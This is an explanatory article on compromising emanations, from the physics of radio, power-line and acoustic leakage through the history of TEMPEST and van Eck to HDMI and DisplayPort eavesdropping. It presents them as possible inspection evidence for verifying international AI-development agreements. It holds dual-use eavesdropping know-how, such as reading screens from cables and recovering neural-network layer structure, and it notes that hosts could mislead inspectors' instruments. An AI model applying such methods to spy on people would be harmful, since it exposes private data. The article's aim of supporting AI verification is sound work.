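# Electromagnetic, power-line and acoustic emanations as close-range evidence of computation

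## How working computers leak, and what an inspector would want to know

Electronic equipment unintentionally gives off radio waves, magnetic fields, ripple on its power line, and sound while it works. Engineers call these signals emanations. They come from the same currents that do the computing, so they change with the work, and someone with a suitable receiver can learn about the work without logging in to the machine or touching it. A physical effect that people can use in this way is a side channel. An emanation is compromising if an outsider can use it to recover the information the machine is processing. TEMPEST, a US government cover name for the study and control of compromising emanations, is now also the name of the protection standards.

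Most people who have studied these emanations wanted either to steal secrets or to protect them. The same physics might help an inspector, who checks a computing facility under an agreement with its owner, the host. Interest in this use comes from proposals to limit or monitor the development of artificial intelligence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), for example, describes signs that might let an outsider tell one kind of AI work from another. Unlike a spy, an inspector may be able to stand openly beside the machines, but the host knows about the instruments and can arrange the equipment to produce misleading readings.

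### Currents, fields and vibrations

A current I in a long straight wire produces a magnetic field of strength I/(2πr) at distance r. If the current is steady, so is the field, and no energy radiates away. When the current changes, the changing magnetic field produces an electric field, which in turn produces more magnetic field, and part of this disturbance travels away as a radio wave. Digital chips run almost entirely on changing currents. *The EM Side–Channel(s)* (Agrawal, Archambeault and colleagues, 2002) explains that current in an ideal chip flows only when some element switches between 0 and 1, and that a square-wave clock times the switching. The current therefore comes in bursts, whose sharp edges spread their energy over a wide range of frequencies.

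The energy also needs an antenna. Any two conductors with a radio-frequency voltage between them will do, and McCloskey, in *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About Dipoles*, a set of NASA training slides, lists the accidental ones: a cable and the chassis, a circuit-board track and the chassis, a badly bonded connector. Cables are the most common culprits. How strongly a cable radiates depends less on the current it carries than on where that current returns. In differential mode the current goes out on one wire and back on its neighbour, and the two fields nearly cancel. In common mode it flows the same way on both wires and returns by some stray path, such as the capacitance to ground. For a cable much shorter than the wavelength, Kuhn (2003), in *Compromising emanations*, gives worst-case estimates of the electric field at distance D, in volts per metre:

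E(differential) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ · f² · l · d · I / D

E(common) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ · f · l · I / D

Here f is the frequency in hertz, l the length of the cable and d the gap between its wires (both in metres), and I the current in amperes. In a one-metre cable with wires 1 mm apart, a differential current of 1 milliampere at 30 MHz produces a field of about 1.2 microvolts per metre at a distance of ten metres. A common-mode current of the same size produces about 3.8 millivolts per metre, some 3,000 times as much. The usual legal limit on interference from home equipment at that distance is about 32 microvolts per metre, which a common-mode current of roughly 8 microamperes is enough to reach. Designers can seldom predict common-mode currents and have to measure them, so two identical computers with different cabling may well radiate differently.

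Changing currents and voltages also make components vibrate, which produces sound. The turns of a coil exert magnetic forces on one another when they carry current, and a magnetic core changes length very slightly as its magnetisation changes. Many ceramic capacitors contain a material that swells and shrinks with the voltage across it, flexing the circuit board underneath. The switching is usually too fast to hear, but when the load rises and falls a few thousand times a second, the parts vibrate at that rate too. Davidov and Oldenburg mention capacitor whine in *TEMPEST@Home* as an everyday leak, along with lights that flicker when the heating comes on.

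Lights flicker when another appliance on the circuit draws more current, because the mains wiring resists that current and the voltage drops a little for everything else. A computer that starts a heavy job causes a smaller drop. Capacitors in its power supply smooth out the fastest changes, but the supply's switching circuits add a ripple of their own. An emanation that leaves along a conductor, such as a wire or pipe, is called a conducted emission, and it can carry fine detail. Agrawal and colleagues found faint high-frequency signals on a smart card's power line, underneath the ordinary supply current. After they demodulated one of these signals, three successive rounds of the DES cipher were plainly visible.

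### A carrier and the work that modulates it

Direct signals from the switching are often weak and lie in crowded parts of the spectrum. It is usually easier to find a strong, regular signal that the machine produces anyway, such as a clock, and watch its strength vary. To a first approximation

s(t) = carrier(t) × activity(t)

where s is the received signal. This is amplitude modulation, as in AM radio, with the computer's work in place of the music. Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, use this formula for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most AI models run.

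If the carrier has frequency f_c, and the activity rises and falls by a fraction m at frequency f_a, the product works out as

[1 + m·cos(2πf_a t)] · cos(2πf_c t) = cos(2πf_c t) + (m/2)·cos(2π(f_c − f_a)t) + (m/2)·cos(2π(f_c + f_a)t)

A receiver shows the carrier with a weaker sideband on each side, and the frequency gap between the carrier and either sideband is the rate at which the computer's activity repeats. In *Path Loss Prediction for Electromagnetic Side-Channel Signals*, Zajic, Prvulovic and Chu (2017) show measurements of a voltage regulator at 382 kHz, with sidebands near 359 and 405 kHz produced by a program that alternated between two activities about 23,000 times a second.

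Tuning a receiver to a modulated carrier can reveal much more than listening directly. Agrawal and colleagues ran an endless 13-step loop on a smart card and held a small metal probe against it. In the direct signal, the harmonics of the clock drowned out the loop, which was visible only on a magnified logarithmic plot. When they used the same probe with a receiver tuned to the clock's 41st harmonic, at 150.88 MHz, the loop was immediately clear. They also tested a server with an encryption card, and the modulated carriers travelled up to forty feet (12 m).

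A computer emits thousands of regular signals, most of which do not depend on the work it is doing. To find those that do, Callan, Zajić and Prvulovic (2015), in *FASE*, ran a program that switched between two activities, such as reading main memory and reading the processor's own cache, at 43.3 kHz. They repeated the run at 43.8, 44.3, 44.8 and 45.3 kHz. A sideband caused by the switching shifts by half a kilohertz each time, while a radio station's frequency does not change. With an antenna 30 cm from the machines, in a city with many radio broadcasters, they traced the modulated signals to three sources.

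Voltage regulators were the strongest emitters at low frequencies. A regulator turns a supply of about 12 volts into about 1 volt by switching the supply on and off several hundred thousand times a second. When the chip draws more current, the regulator keeps the supply on for more of each cycle, which changes the strength of its emission. The processor cores, memory and memory controller often have separate regulators that switch at different frequencies, so a listener can follow each component separately.

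By contrast, the signal from memory refresh, the periodic rewriting that keeps data in memory chips from fading, was strongest when the memory was idle, because heavy use upsets the regular timing of the refreshes. Anyone who assumed that a stronger signal meant a busier machine would mistake idle memory for busy memory.

The remaining source was the memory's clock. Manufacturers often use a spread-spectrum clock here, whose frequency varies slightly so that the emission is spread over a band rather than concentrated at a single frequency. Callan and colleagues could still detect the modulation. The main processor clock's signal was weak on their machines and did not vary with the work, though one might have expected it to be the best source.

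### Near field and far field

Close to a source, most of the field's energy moves out and back as the current alternates, rather than radiating away. The magnetic field of a small current loop has terms that shrink with distance as 1/r, 1/r² and 1/r³. These terms are equal in size where r is the wavelength divided by 2π. Well inside that distance, in the near field, the 1/r³ term dominates, so doubling the distance cuts the magnetic field to an eighth. Well beyond it, in the far field, only the radiated 1/r term matters, and doubling the distance halves the field.

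The boundary between the near and far fields is closer to the source at higher frequencies. At 5 GHz the wavelength is 6 cm, and the far field of a small source begins about 1 cm away. For a regulator at 300 kHz the boundary is at 160 m, and for a power supply switching at 60 kHz it is at about 800 m. A person in a server room is therefore in the far field of a machine's gigahertz emissions but deep in the near field of its regulators.

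Real equipment only roughly follows these rules. Zajic and colleagues expected a pure 1/r³ decline at 215 kHz, but their measurements out to 3 m fitted a mixture of 1/r² and 1/r³, as if the source were a short straight wire and a loop together. At about 1 and 2.6 GHz the 1/r law fitted well. Their source was a single small circuit board, and the far field of a larger source can start further away. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) puts the boundary at 2D²/λ, where D is the largest dimension of the source and λ is the wavelength. By this formula, if the whole of a 30 cm graphics card radiates at 5 GHz, the far field starts 3 m away. Closer than that, energy does travel outward, but its pattern still changes with distance. Reflections cause further variation, and Kuhn reports that field strength inside a building can vary by a factor of ten within a metre. A reading at one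 spot is therefore a poor measure of a source's strength.

### Decibels, noise and averaging

Engineers write such ratios in decibels (dB). A ratio of two powers P₁ and P₂ is 10·log₁₀(P₁/P₂) dB, so 10 dB is a factor of 10 in power and 20 dB is a factor of 100. Power is proportional to the square of field strength, so 20 dB is also a factor of 10 in field strength. Moving ten times farther away weakens the signal by 20 dB in the far field and by 60 dB in a near field that falls as 1/r³.

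Whether a receiver can use a signal depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, the power of the wanted signal divided by the power of everything else in the same band. Heat sets a lower limit on the noise. Any resistor at temperature T can deliver a noise power of kTB, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and B is the bandwidth. At room temperature this is 4 × 10⁻²¹ watts in a 1 Hz band and 2 × 10⁻¹³ watts in a 50 MHz band. Other people's equipment often adds far more. In the survey data that Kuhn uses, the average noise at 1 MHz is about 54 dB above the thermal level at a quiet rural site and 77 dB above it in a business district.

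He puts the whole chain into one expression:

S/N = (E · G_a · G_p) / (a_d · a_w · E_n · f_r)

E is the field strength near the machine, G_a the gain of the antenna and G_p the gain from processing. The denominator contains the losses from distance (a_d) and walls (a_w), the background noise (E_n) and the receiver's own noise (f_r). In decibels, multiplication becomes addition and division becomes subtraction. One of his examples has a field of 41 dB above a microvolt per metre, measured 1 m from the machine in a 50 MHz band. Thirty metres of distance subtracts 30 dB, a thin wall 5 dB, background noise 27 dB and receiver noise 10 dB. A directional antenna adds 16 dB and processing adds 15 dB. The result is 0 dB, which means the signal and noise are equally strong. Interference law is meant to protect radio and television reception, and it allows emissions about 61 dB stronger than the field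 in this example, so a legal machine may in principle be detectable at a great distance.

The 15 dB processing gain comes from averaging 32 repetitions. When a listener exactly aligns N copies of the same signal, the signal voltages add directly while the noise partly cancels, so the signal-to-noise ratio in power rises by a factor of N. (Kuhn writes √N because he uses voltages.) A thousand aligned repetitions give 30 dB. Without a way to align them, the listener can only average the received power and look for a small excess above the noise. Random fluctuations in that average shrink by a factor of √N, so a thousand repetitions give 15 dB and a million give 30 dB.

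Repeated recordings of a computer's emanations are hard to align. Clocks drift, and Callan and colleagues point out that the same task varies in duration between repetitions. Horvath and colleagues found that a GPU's scheduling makes the timing of a given step vary by several clock cycles between runs.

### Five questions

To tell whether a machine is on, an inspector can measure a band 1 Hz wide for several minutes. Following individual operations takes megahertz of bandwidth, which lets in much more noise. This is the main reason the five questions below run from easy to hard.

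An inspector who only wants to know whether computers are running nearby can look for a steady signal, because clocks and memory refresh run even in an idle machine. Lamps, lifts and chargers also emit steady signals, so the inspector has to distinguish computers from these. Memory refresh helps because industry standards fix its average interval at 7.8 microseconds, and Callan and colleagues found its signal at roughly the same frequencies, multiples of 128 kHz, on every system they tested.

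An inspector cannot tell how many machines are running from radio strength alone. The powers of unsynchronised sources add up, so a hundred equal machines are 20 dB stronger than one, but in the far field a single machine at a tenth of the distance is also 20 dB stronger. The electrical feed is a better place to measure because it carries the combined current of all the machines, although this includes the current drawn by any fans and pumps on the same feed.

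Emissions from voltage regulators are a promising way to tell whether a computer is working at a given moment. In *A New Side-Channel Vulnerability on Modern Computers* (Sehatbakhsh, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2020), laptops emitted strong spikes at the regulator's frequency while the processor worked and much weaker ones while it was idle, because a lightly loaded regulator skips some of its cycles. The signal carried several metres, and also through an office wall. When the researchers switched off both of the processor's power-saving systems in the laptop's settings, the spikes stayed strong whatever the processor did. A host could do the same by using some extra electricity, so a faint signal is better evidence that a computer is idle than a strong signal is that it is working, provided nobody has shielded the machine.

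An inspector would also want to know what kind of work the computers are doing. For AI, the most important distinction is between training, which builds or changes a model, and inference, which runs a finished one. Telling them apart requires the pattern of activity over time. The size of a job is a poor guide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the feasibility of using the number of chips in a job as low, because a state that controls all the work can split a large job into small, innocent-looking ones. Electrical patterns look more promising. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a passive meter outside the chip can detect synchronous training, in which many chips work in step, inside a declared inference workload. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) has a similar aim and uses current measurements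 on an NVIDIA H200.

*What exactly is it computing?* This could mean the design of a model, its numerical weights, or the data passing through it. Emanations that reveal any of these are called compromising, and the host has the strongest reason to object to their collection. This information is also the hardest to obtain, because a GPU runs thousands of operations at once and the signal from each is noise for the others. Xiao and colleagues nevertheless recovered the layer structure of neural networks from several metres away.

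### Four positions

How many of these questions an inspector can answer depends on where the host allows the instrument to be placed. In the table, zero is the reading in the aisle, 1 m from a machine, and the other values follow the ideal 1/r³ and 1/r laws. The distances are examples.

| Position | Distance | Magnetic near field (300 kHz) | Radiated field (5 GHz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the machine | 10 cm | +60 dB | +20 dB |
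| In the aisle | 1 m | 0 dB | 0 dB |
| At the building wall | 10 m | −60 dB | −20 dB |
| Outside the fence | 100 m | −120 dB | −40 dB |

At the two outdoor positions, the building also weakens the signal. In one study that Kuhn cites, this loss was between 5 and 45 dB in about 90% of measurements at 35 and 150 MHz, and a deliberately shielded room would add to it. Outside the fence, the regulator signals are therefore practically undetectable, and only a strong radiated signal has much chance of being detected. In the aisle, there is plenty of signal, but many similar machines emit at nearly the same frequencies. At the machine, the near field declines so steeply with distance that a small probe picks up the component beneath it strongly and neighbouring components hardly at all. Callan and colleagues used such probes to trace each signal to its component.

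The table does not apply to wires, where loss depends more on the circuit than on the distance. In a small study of four New York homes, also reported in Kuhn, signals between 1 and 60 MHz lost about 10 dB on average between two sockets on the same circuit and 40 dB between sockets on different circuits. An inspector with access to the right cable at the building wall may be better placed than one standing in the aisle with an antenna.

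## Cipher machines and the origin of TEMPEST, 1943 to the 1960s

The US military learned about compromising emanations by accident. During the Second World War, its main secure teleprinter links used one-time tapes, which were paper tapes punched with random characters. The 131-B2 mixer, supplied by Bell Telephone, combined each character of a message with the next character on the tape.

A teleprinter represents a letter by five elements, each of them 1 (current) or 0 (no current). The mixer worked through them one by one:

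c = p ⊕ k

Here p is an element of the message, k the matching element of the key, and c the element sent on the line. The symbol ⊕ gives 0 when p and k are the same and 1 when they differ. In the standard code the letter A is 11000. With the key 01101 it becomes 10101, which is the code for Y. The receiving station has a copy of the tape and applies the same key to recover A. All 32 keys are equally likely, so any character can turn into any other, and someone who taps the line learns nothing about the message's content. Cipher Machines and Cryptology's *The Origin of TEMPEST* calls the system absolutely unbreakable, which is true as long as the tapes stay secret and nobody uses one twice.

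### The spike on the oscilloscope

In 1943 a researcher at Bell Labs noticed that whenever a 131-B2 stepped to the next character, a spike appeared on an oscilloscope some distance away. On closer examination, the spikes revealed the message itself. The story comes from *TEMPEST* (1972), a once-secret article by the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government.

The cipher was sound, but a listener could read the message without the key because the mixer handled the message before encrypting it. It did so with relays, which are switches that an electromagnet opens and closes. Military teleprinter circuits carried a current of 60 milliamperes, and Navy Radio's *US Navy Teletype Equipment and Emanations Security* traces the leak to this current being switched on and off. The relays handled the five elements of each character in a fixed order, so a listener could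 identify each element by its timing. In the simplest arrangement, where a relay operates for a 1 and stays still for a 0, two pulses followed by three gaps mean A.

Bell reported the signals to the Army's Signal Corps, which doubted that anyone could exploit such tiny signals outside a laboratory and asked for proof. Bell's engineers moved into a building on Varick Street in New York, about 80 feet (24 m) across the road from a Signal Corps cipher centre, and recorded signals for about an hour. Three or four hours later they had recovered about 75% of the plain text. According to the NSA article, others have rarely matched that speed.

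The engineers' task was easier because they knew the code and the machine, which their own company had sold. It also helped that the mixer handled one character at a time. American teleprinters of the period typically ran at about six characters a second, which leaves some 20 milliseconds between one element and the next. A graphics processor performs thousands of operations at once, without such gaps between them.

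*A History of U.S. Communications Security* (Boak, 1973), a set of lectures for NSA staff, gives a fuller version of the story. The 1972 article repeats long passages of these lectures almost word for word, so they are effectively one account, written more than twenty years after the event. Boak had some of Bell's wartime records to work from, but the Signal Corps' sceptical reply is less certain, and both versions say only that the officers are "alleged" to have given it.

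### Three remedies and a guarded zone

Bell Labs spent about six months on the problem and found that the signals escaped as radio waves, as currents along power and signal lines, and as magnetic fields around the relays. The magnetic fields were very hard to suppress, but even strong ones disappeared within about 30 feet (9 m). Bell suggested shielding against the radio waves and magnetic fields, filtering the lines, and masking the signals with electrical noise.

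Boak explains why shielding, filtering and masking each fell short. The emanations ranged in frequency from almost zero to about a gigahertz, and five machines of the same model could radiate at five different sets of frequencies and strengths. A single machine's emanations also changed from day to day with the humidity and the wear on its contacts. Shields and filters therefore had to work across nearly the whole range, which made filters big, heavy and expensive. A filter on the signal line also had to let the encrypted message through while blocking the plain text. Masking noise was hard to spread evenly over so many frequencies, and it could interfere with television sets and aircraft beacons.

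This variability would also be a problem for an inspector, because a recording of one machine would be an unreliable template for recognising others of the same model.

Bell built a modified mixer, the 131-A-1, with shielding and filters. The engineers had to enclose the machine almost completely to contain its signals. As a result, it overheated, its controls were hard to reach, and it was extremely difficult to maintain. The Signal Corps had hoped for a kit it could send to units in the field, but this design required shipping every mixer back for rebuilding. The Corps rejected it and instead advised commanders to control a zone about 100 feet (30 m) in diameter around each communications centre.

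That was cheap but inadequate. A circle 100 feet across extends only 50 feet from its centre, and the Bell engineers had read the traffic from 80 feet away. A zone also does not stop signals that leave along a wire. Because it keeps people away without weakening the emanations, it offers no protection against an inspector whom the host has let into the building.

### Rediscovery and the first standards

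After the war, the people who knew about the problem went home, and the files were scattered or destroyed. The CIA rediscovered the problem in 1951 while experimenting with the same mixer, and read plain text about a quarter of a mile (400 m) down the signal line. Filters reduced the signals on the line fairly well, but the radio signals continued. NSA's predecessor, the Armed Forces Security Agency, then sent a letter to all US signals intelligence sites. Boak dates the letter to November 1953, with a question mark. Each site had to control a zone of 200 feet (61 m) in every direction, run at least ten teleprinter devices at once, or obtain a waiver.

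Officials chose 200 feet because it was the largest zone they thought most sites could manage, not because of any measurement. If the field falls off as 1/r, moving a listener from 80 to 200 feet weakens the signal by only 8 dB. The rule about ten machines was a form of masking. If all ten produce equally strong signals, the other nine together are about 9.5 dB stronger than the one the listener wants.

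Meanwhile NSA tested its other cipher machines and found that all of them radiated. Many of these machines encrypted messages with turning wheels called rotors, and the voltage on their power lines fluctuated with the number of rotors turning. The fluctuations disclosed part of what the mechanism was doing, though not the message itself, and NSA analysts had already concluded that an enemy could make damaging use of such knowledge. An inspector who measures the current into a computer hall would rely on the same effect.

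By 1955 engineers had tried several ways to suppress the emanations, with little success. In one, they altered teleprinters so that all the relays operated together and produced one spike per character instead of five. If the relays had been identical, the height of the spike would have shown only how many had operated. Ten characters use exactly two relays, for example, so they would have looked the same. In practice the height varied from character to character, and analysts could still read the text quickly. Engineers also built a ten-wire system meant to make every character radiate identically, but they could not keep it balanced. They also tried and abandoned hydraulics as a replacement for electricity.

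The Navy's research laboratory had the first real success in late 1956, when its engineers redesigned the critical circuits to run at one or two volts instead of 60 or 120, and on microamperes instead of milliamperes. With some shielding and filtering, components whose signals had in theory been readable half a mile (800 m) away became undetectable beyond 20 feet (6 m). Under the 1/r law, that is a reduction of about 42 dB. (A modern graphics processor also runs at about 1 volt, but it can draw hundreds of amperes, so the low voltage does not keep its emanations weak.) Communications staff objected that low-voltage signals would be unreliable over long cables and through switchboards. NSA made the feature optional, and almost every site installed the new machines without full suppression.

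Formal standards followed in 1958, when the US armed services adopted the aim of not processing secrets on equipment that radiated beyond 50 feet, the distance they took a typical site to control. A document called NAG-1 described how to test a machine and gave curves for the maximum signal strength allowed. Canada and Britain adopted the policy in 1959, and the first US national plan for communications security, written the same year, extended the concern to computers. Current TEMPEST standards still combine test limits with zones.

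Some office machines could not come close to meeting the 50-foot target. Ordinary teleprinters were usually hard to read much beyond 200 feet, but in field tests the Flexowriter, an automatic electric typewriter, was typically readable at more than 1,000 feet (300 m) and once at 3,200 feet (975 m), even in electrically noisy surroundings. Boak also describes a test in which NSA drove a van full of receivers away from a building where dozens of machines were running. Close to the building, the van picked up a jumble of signals. About 600 feet (180 m) away, most of them had faded, but the crew could still read one machine, a Justowriter. Running many machines together therefore protects the quieter ones much better than the loudest, and a signal picked up from a distance may reveal little about the other machines in the room.

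A government committee responded by barring existing Flexowriters from secret work overseas and allowing them in the United States only for the lowest level of classified material, inside a 400-foot (120 m) zone. Machines in shielded rooms were exempt, and many users carried on under waivers. A binding directive for the whole Defense Department came in December 1964, and NSA's version took effect in June 1966. Sites that could not rely on distance bought shielded rooms. The Atomic Energy Commission acquired more than 50 for its computers. The Navy had a large one in Washington, but according to Boak, its staff left the door open most of the time.

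It is less clear how much the Soviet Union gained from these leaks. In 1954 it published limits on radio interference that were much stricter for teleprinters than for industrial motors, although teleprinters were quieter. This suggests that Soviet engineers already understood the danger. In 1962 a US officer in Japan found an antenna hidden under the eaves of a hospital about 100 feet from his cipher centre, and it was gone the next day. Boak concluded that very few US sites were probably under attack, and that any success was fragmentary and costly. However, the historian David Easter finds in *The impact of ‘Tempest’ on Anglo-American communications security and intelligence, 1943–1970* (2021) that the Soviet Union did read diplomatic traffic from Western embassies in Moscow by exploiting such leaks.

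### Two embassies in London

In the early 1950s, British officials were also alarmed to learn that cipher machines could radiate plain text for up to 200 yards (180 m), three times the American zone, and that nearby copper pipes could worsen the problem (Aldrich, 2012, *Whitehall wiring*). Even the much admired Rockex II cipher machine was potentially vulnerable. Partly in response, the government set up a separate agency for communications security in 1953.

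Britain also seems to have used the effect against others. The best-known cases involve Peter Wright, a scientist at MI5, the domestic security service. According to Crypto Museum's *Peter Wright*, a 1956 operation called ENGULF recovered the settings of Egyptian cipher machines from recordings of their sound. The machines were Hagelins, a mechanical type that many governments bought. An online *Book Review* of Wright's memoir, *Spycatcher*, adds that the eavesdroppers listened to the Egyptian embassy's operator setting up the machine each morning. The sounds could help the British decipher the whole day's messages, which they could intercept in the ordinary way. Researchers have since recovered keys from the sound of modern computers.

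American tests make this plausible. NSA found that a microphone generally had to be in the same room as the machine, and that a single sheet of paper in front of the keyboard could spoil the recording. But a telephone left off the hook could serve as the microphone. In one test described by Boak, staff put a small cipher machine a few feet from a telephone at Fort Meade in Maryland, recorded it from another handset about 25 miles (40 km) away, and found that each key still had its own recognisable sound.

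The French case began in 1960, when Britain was interested in joining the European Economic Community and the prime minister wanted to know whether President de Gaulle would block it. Kuhn and Anderson's *Soft Tempest* retells the story. British codebreakers failed to break the French diplomatic cipher, but Wright and his assistant Tony Sale noticed a faint second signal on the encrypted traffic and built equipment to extract it. The second signal was the plain text, which had leaked through the cipher machine. Crypto Museum reports that Britain read the French embassy's traffic this way until 1963.

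Boak describes the same mechanism, in which a weak emanation gets into the outgoing line or transmitter, or slightly distorts the encrypted pulses, and the plain text "hitchhikes" as far as the encrypted message goes. A guarded zone is useless against this because the eavesdropper can work at the far end. NSA had checked US transmissions for such traces for several years and had found no proven case in which they endangered real traffic.

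The official documents support the methods, but the accounts of the two operations trace back to Wright's memoir. The British government spent years trying to suppress the memoir under the Official Secrets Act (Robarge, 2025, *To Catch a Spy*), which suggests that it contained real secrets but doesn't confirm any particular one. Wright was wrong on at least one technical matter. He wrote that the Americans had no idea how a Soviet bug found in their Moscow embassy worked and needed his help, but FBI files released much later show that they understood it well in 1952 and could copy it. Crypto Museum, which points this out, thinks they probably kept that knowledge from him.

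Easter's research offers some support for this wider picture. He finds that emanations became an important source of intelligence for NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, particularly against developing countries and NATO allies, categories that include Egypt and France. But he also cites Wright on the embassy operations, so his account is only partly independent of Wright's.

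## Reading a screen from outside the room: van Eck's experiment and its successors

Until the mid-1980s, most people outside government who knew about compromising emanations assumed that only professionals with very sophisticated equipment could exploit them. Kuhn mentions one of the few public warnings, an 18-page booklet that a Swedish government committee issued in 1984. A year later, Wim van Eck of the Dutch post and telephone company's research laboratory brought the idea to a wide audience with *Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units*, which showed that an ordinary television set with about $15 of extra parts could display text from a computer screen in a nearby building. People sometimes call his technique van Eck phreaking.

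### How a television showed another machine's screen

Computer terminals of the time used cathode-ray tubes, as televisions did. A beam of electrons sweeps across the screen line by line, from left to right, and starts again at the top about 50 times a second. The video signal switches the beam on for a bright dot and off for a dark one. Van Eck measured a terminal that sent about 11 million dots a second. The terminal amplified the video signal from a few volts to several hundred before applying it to the tube, which made it the strongest emission that varied with the text on the screen.

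The sharp edges of the pulses spread the signal over several hundred megahertz, and the same information repeats many times across that range. An eavesdropper therefore needs to receive only one slice of it, with a bandwidth in hertz of at least half the number of dots per second. For this terminal that is about 5.5 MHz, so a television, which takes in about 8 MHz, is sufficient. Its circuits turn the strength of the received signal into brightness, as they would for a broadcast. The television showed a copy of the screen in dark letters on a light background.

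At first this copy would not stay still. A broadcaster adds synchronisation pulses that tell the television when each line and each new picture begins, but a terminal does not radiate these pulses in a form that a television can use. The picture therefore drifts sideways and up or down. Van Eck made the missing pulses himself, with an oscillator that he could adjust between 15 and 20 kHz to match the terminal's line frequency. The picture frequency follows from it:

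f(line) = k × f(picture)

where k is the number of lines. With 312 lines and 50 pictures a second, for example, the line frequency is 15.6 kHz. A $10 circuit divided the oscillator's frequency by k to produce the second set of pulses, so the operator had only one knob to turn. Van Eck thought any electronics amateur could design and build the device within a few days.

Some terminals ran at nearly the same frequencies as a television, so an ordinary television could show their display without any added device. The Dutch radio authorities had received complaints from people whose televisions were showing information from a nearby travel agency.

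### How far away it worked

With a simple antenna, van Eck got a clear picture about 50 m from terminals in plastic cases and 10 m from those in metal cases. All the terminals met the interference limits then under discussion. He estimated maximum distances of about 1 km for plastic cases and 200 m for metal ones.

The estimates are twenty times the measured distances, which under the 1/r law requires another 26 dB. Van Eck expected at least 10 dB from a directional antenna and up to 3 dB from helpful reflections. The remaining 13 dB or so would have to come from tuning to the terminals' strongest emissions, which lay between the broadcast bands that his television could receive. This is plausible, since he measured peaks up to 15 dB above the neighbouring frequencies, but he did not demonstrate reception at a kilometre.

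Van Eck showed that the method worked outside the laboratory. His team put the equipment in a car, parked outside a building where someone was using a word processor, and photographed the text on their television. In February 1985 they repeated the experiment in London with the BBC, using a van with a 10 m mast. Many people watched, but nobody asked what the team was doing.

Van Eck also found that having many terminals in one room gave little protection against eavesdropping. Like the wartime cipher machines, terminals of the same model differed in their strongest frequencies, so an eavesdropper could tune in to a single terminal.

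The paper mattered partly because the American and NATO test standards were secret, so a bank could not test its terminals against the official limits. Van Eck published a test that anyone could use, which was to check whether a television receiver at a chosen distance could reproduce the screen. He also proposed a defence in which the terminal would draw its lines in a secret, changing order. He estimated that this would cost about $20 per terminal, whereas good shielding could double or triple the terminal's price.

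### From tubes to digital cables

Later screens had many more pixels, and a television's 8 MHz bandwidth was no longer enough to separate them. Kuhn's *Eavesdropping attacks on computer displays* (2006) recommends at least 20 to 50 MHz. With a receiver tuned to 480 MHz and a bandwidth of 50 MHz, Kuhn could read text from a tube monitor. The received image showed a bright mark wherever the beam switched on or off along a line, so only the left and right edges of each stroke were visible. Those edges are enough to recognise most letters, but photographs have softer edges and are much harder to make out.

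Flat-panel displays can also be read from a distance, although many people believed they were safe because they work at low voltages and have no electron beam. In *Electromagnetic Eavesdropping Risks of Flat-Panel Displays* (2004), Kuhn tested a Toshiba laptop with an 800 × 600 screen. At 3 m, its text was readable even in a single frame (one complete picture). He then moved the antenna 10 m away, with two offices and three plasterboard walls in between. A 160-millisecond recording containing 12 frames gave an easily readable window of text, although more than a hundred other computers were running in the building.

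A small probe showed that the signal came from the cable through the laptop's hinge, not from the panel. The cable, about 30 cm long, carried the pixels as a rapid series of bits in differential mode, but the fields of the paired wires did not cancel completely.

Kuhn also received text at 3 m from a desktop screen connected by a DVI digital video cable. DVI and its successor HDMI turn each 8-bit colour value into a 10-bit pattern. The eavesdropper's image depends on these patterns, not on how bright the colours look. Two particular shades of grey gave an excellent signal, while black text on white gave a considerably weaker one. A screen's colour scheme therefore affects how easily someone can read it from a distance.

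Erdeljan and Kuhn (2025), in *Multiband Pixel Colour Classification from HDMI Emissions*, tried to make more colour combinations readable. They recorded emissions from an HDMI cable 12 m away, in the corridor of an ordinary office building, in six overlapping frequency bands. Their software combined the recordings and worked out which bit patterns stood for the same colour. Some labels on the screen, such as a file name, became readable only after this last step. The screen was an easy target because its resolution was 640 × 480, but they still describe the results as far from perfect.

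DisplayPort, a newer type of connection, combines the pixel data with a pseudo-random sequence of bits, so an eavesdropper using the older methods sees only noise. But the sequence is not secret. In *Eavesdropping risks of the DisplayPort video interface* (2023), Erdeljan generated a copy of it, kept the copy in step with the target, and recovered readable text from 8 m away. The attack works best when the screen contains only a few colours. Erdeljan and Kuhn published the method in a 2026 journal article, *Electromagnetic eavesdropping on DisplayPort*. Encryption with a secret key would be a much better defence, and Kuhn pointed out that a copy-protection system planned for DVI would provide it as a side effect.

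### Deep-TEMPEST and its error rates

Most of these experiments produced pictures for a person to judge. Fernández, Martínez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep-TEMPEST*, instead measured how many characters were reconstructed incorrectly. They placed an antenna close to an HDMI cable and used a software-defined radio, a fairly cheap receiver that digitises a band of frequencies for a computer to process.

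Their 1600 × 900 screen had a pixel clock of 108 MHz, so each of the three colour channels carried about 1.08 billion bits a second. The radio could take at most 50 million samples a second, so each sample mixed together more than 20 bits from every channel. Nobody can recover the individual bits from such samples, so the researchers trained a neural network to estimate the most likely picture, using examples of screens and the signals they produce. They had about 1,300 real recordings and 2,200 simulated ones, and kept some of these for testing.

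The researchers scored the results by running text-recognition software on both the original and the recovered picture and counting the characters that differed. An existing eavesdropping program, gr-tempest, had an error rate of 92%. The network reduced this to 35% when trained only on real recordings, and to 30% when trained on simulations first. After training on simulations, it needed only a tenth of the real recordings to reach 35%.

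The network was less accurate on unfamiliar material. In one example with a different screen resolution, the error rate was 50%. In a simulated test with fonts absent from its training data, the rate rose from about 30% to 49%, though brief extra training brought it back down.

Fernández and colleagues argue that a human reader could fill in most of the wrong characters. This is reasonable for ordinary sentences, but a list of computing jobs consists largely of names and numbers, which are harder to guess. If each character independently has a 30% chance of being wrong, an eight-character job name has only a 6% chance of being read correctly (0.7⁸ ≈ 0.06). The experiment also provides little evidence about range, because the antenna was beside the cable. The network worked from one frame at a time, though, and the researchers suggest giving it several consecutive frames.

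### Sixty copies a second

A computer sends the whole picture to the screen again and again, even when nothing on it changes. A 1920 × 1080 picture actually occupies 2200 × 1125 pixel periods, because there are short gaps after each line and each frame. At 60 frames a second, the pixel clock is

2200 × 1125 × 60 = 148.5 million pixels per second

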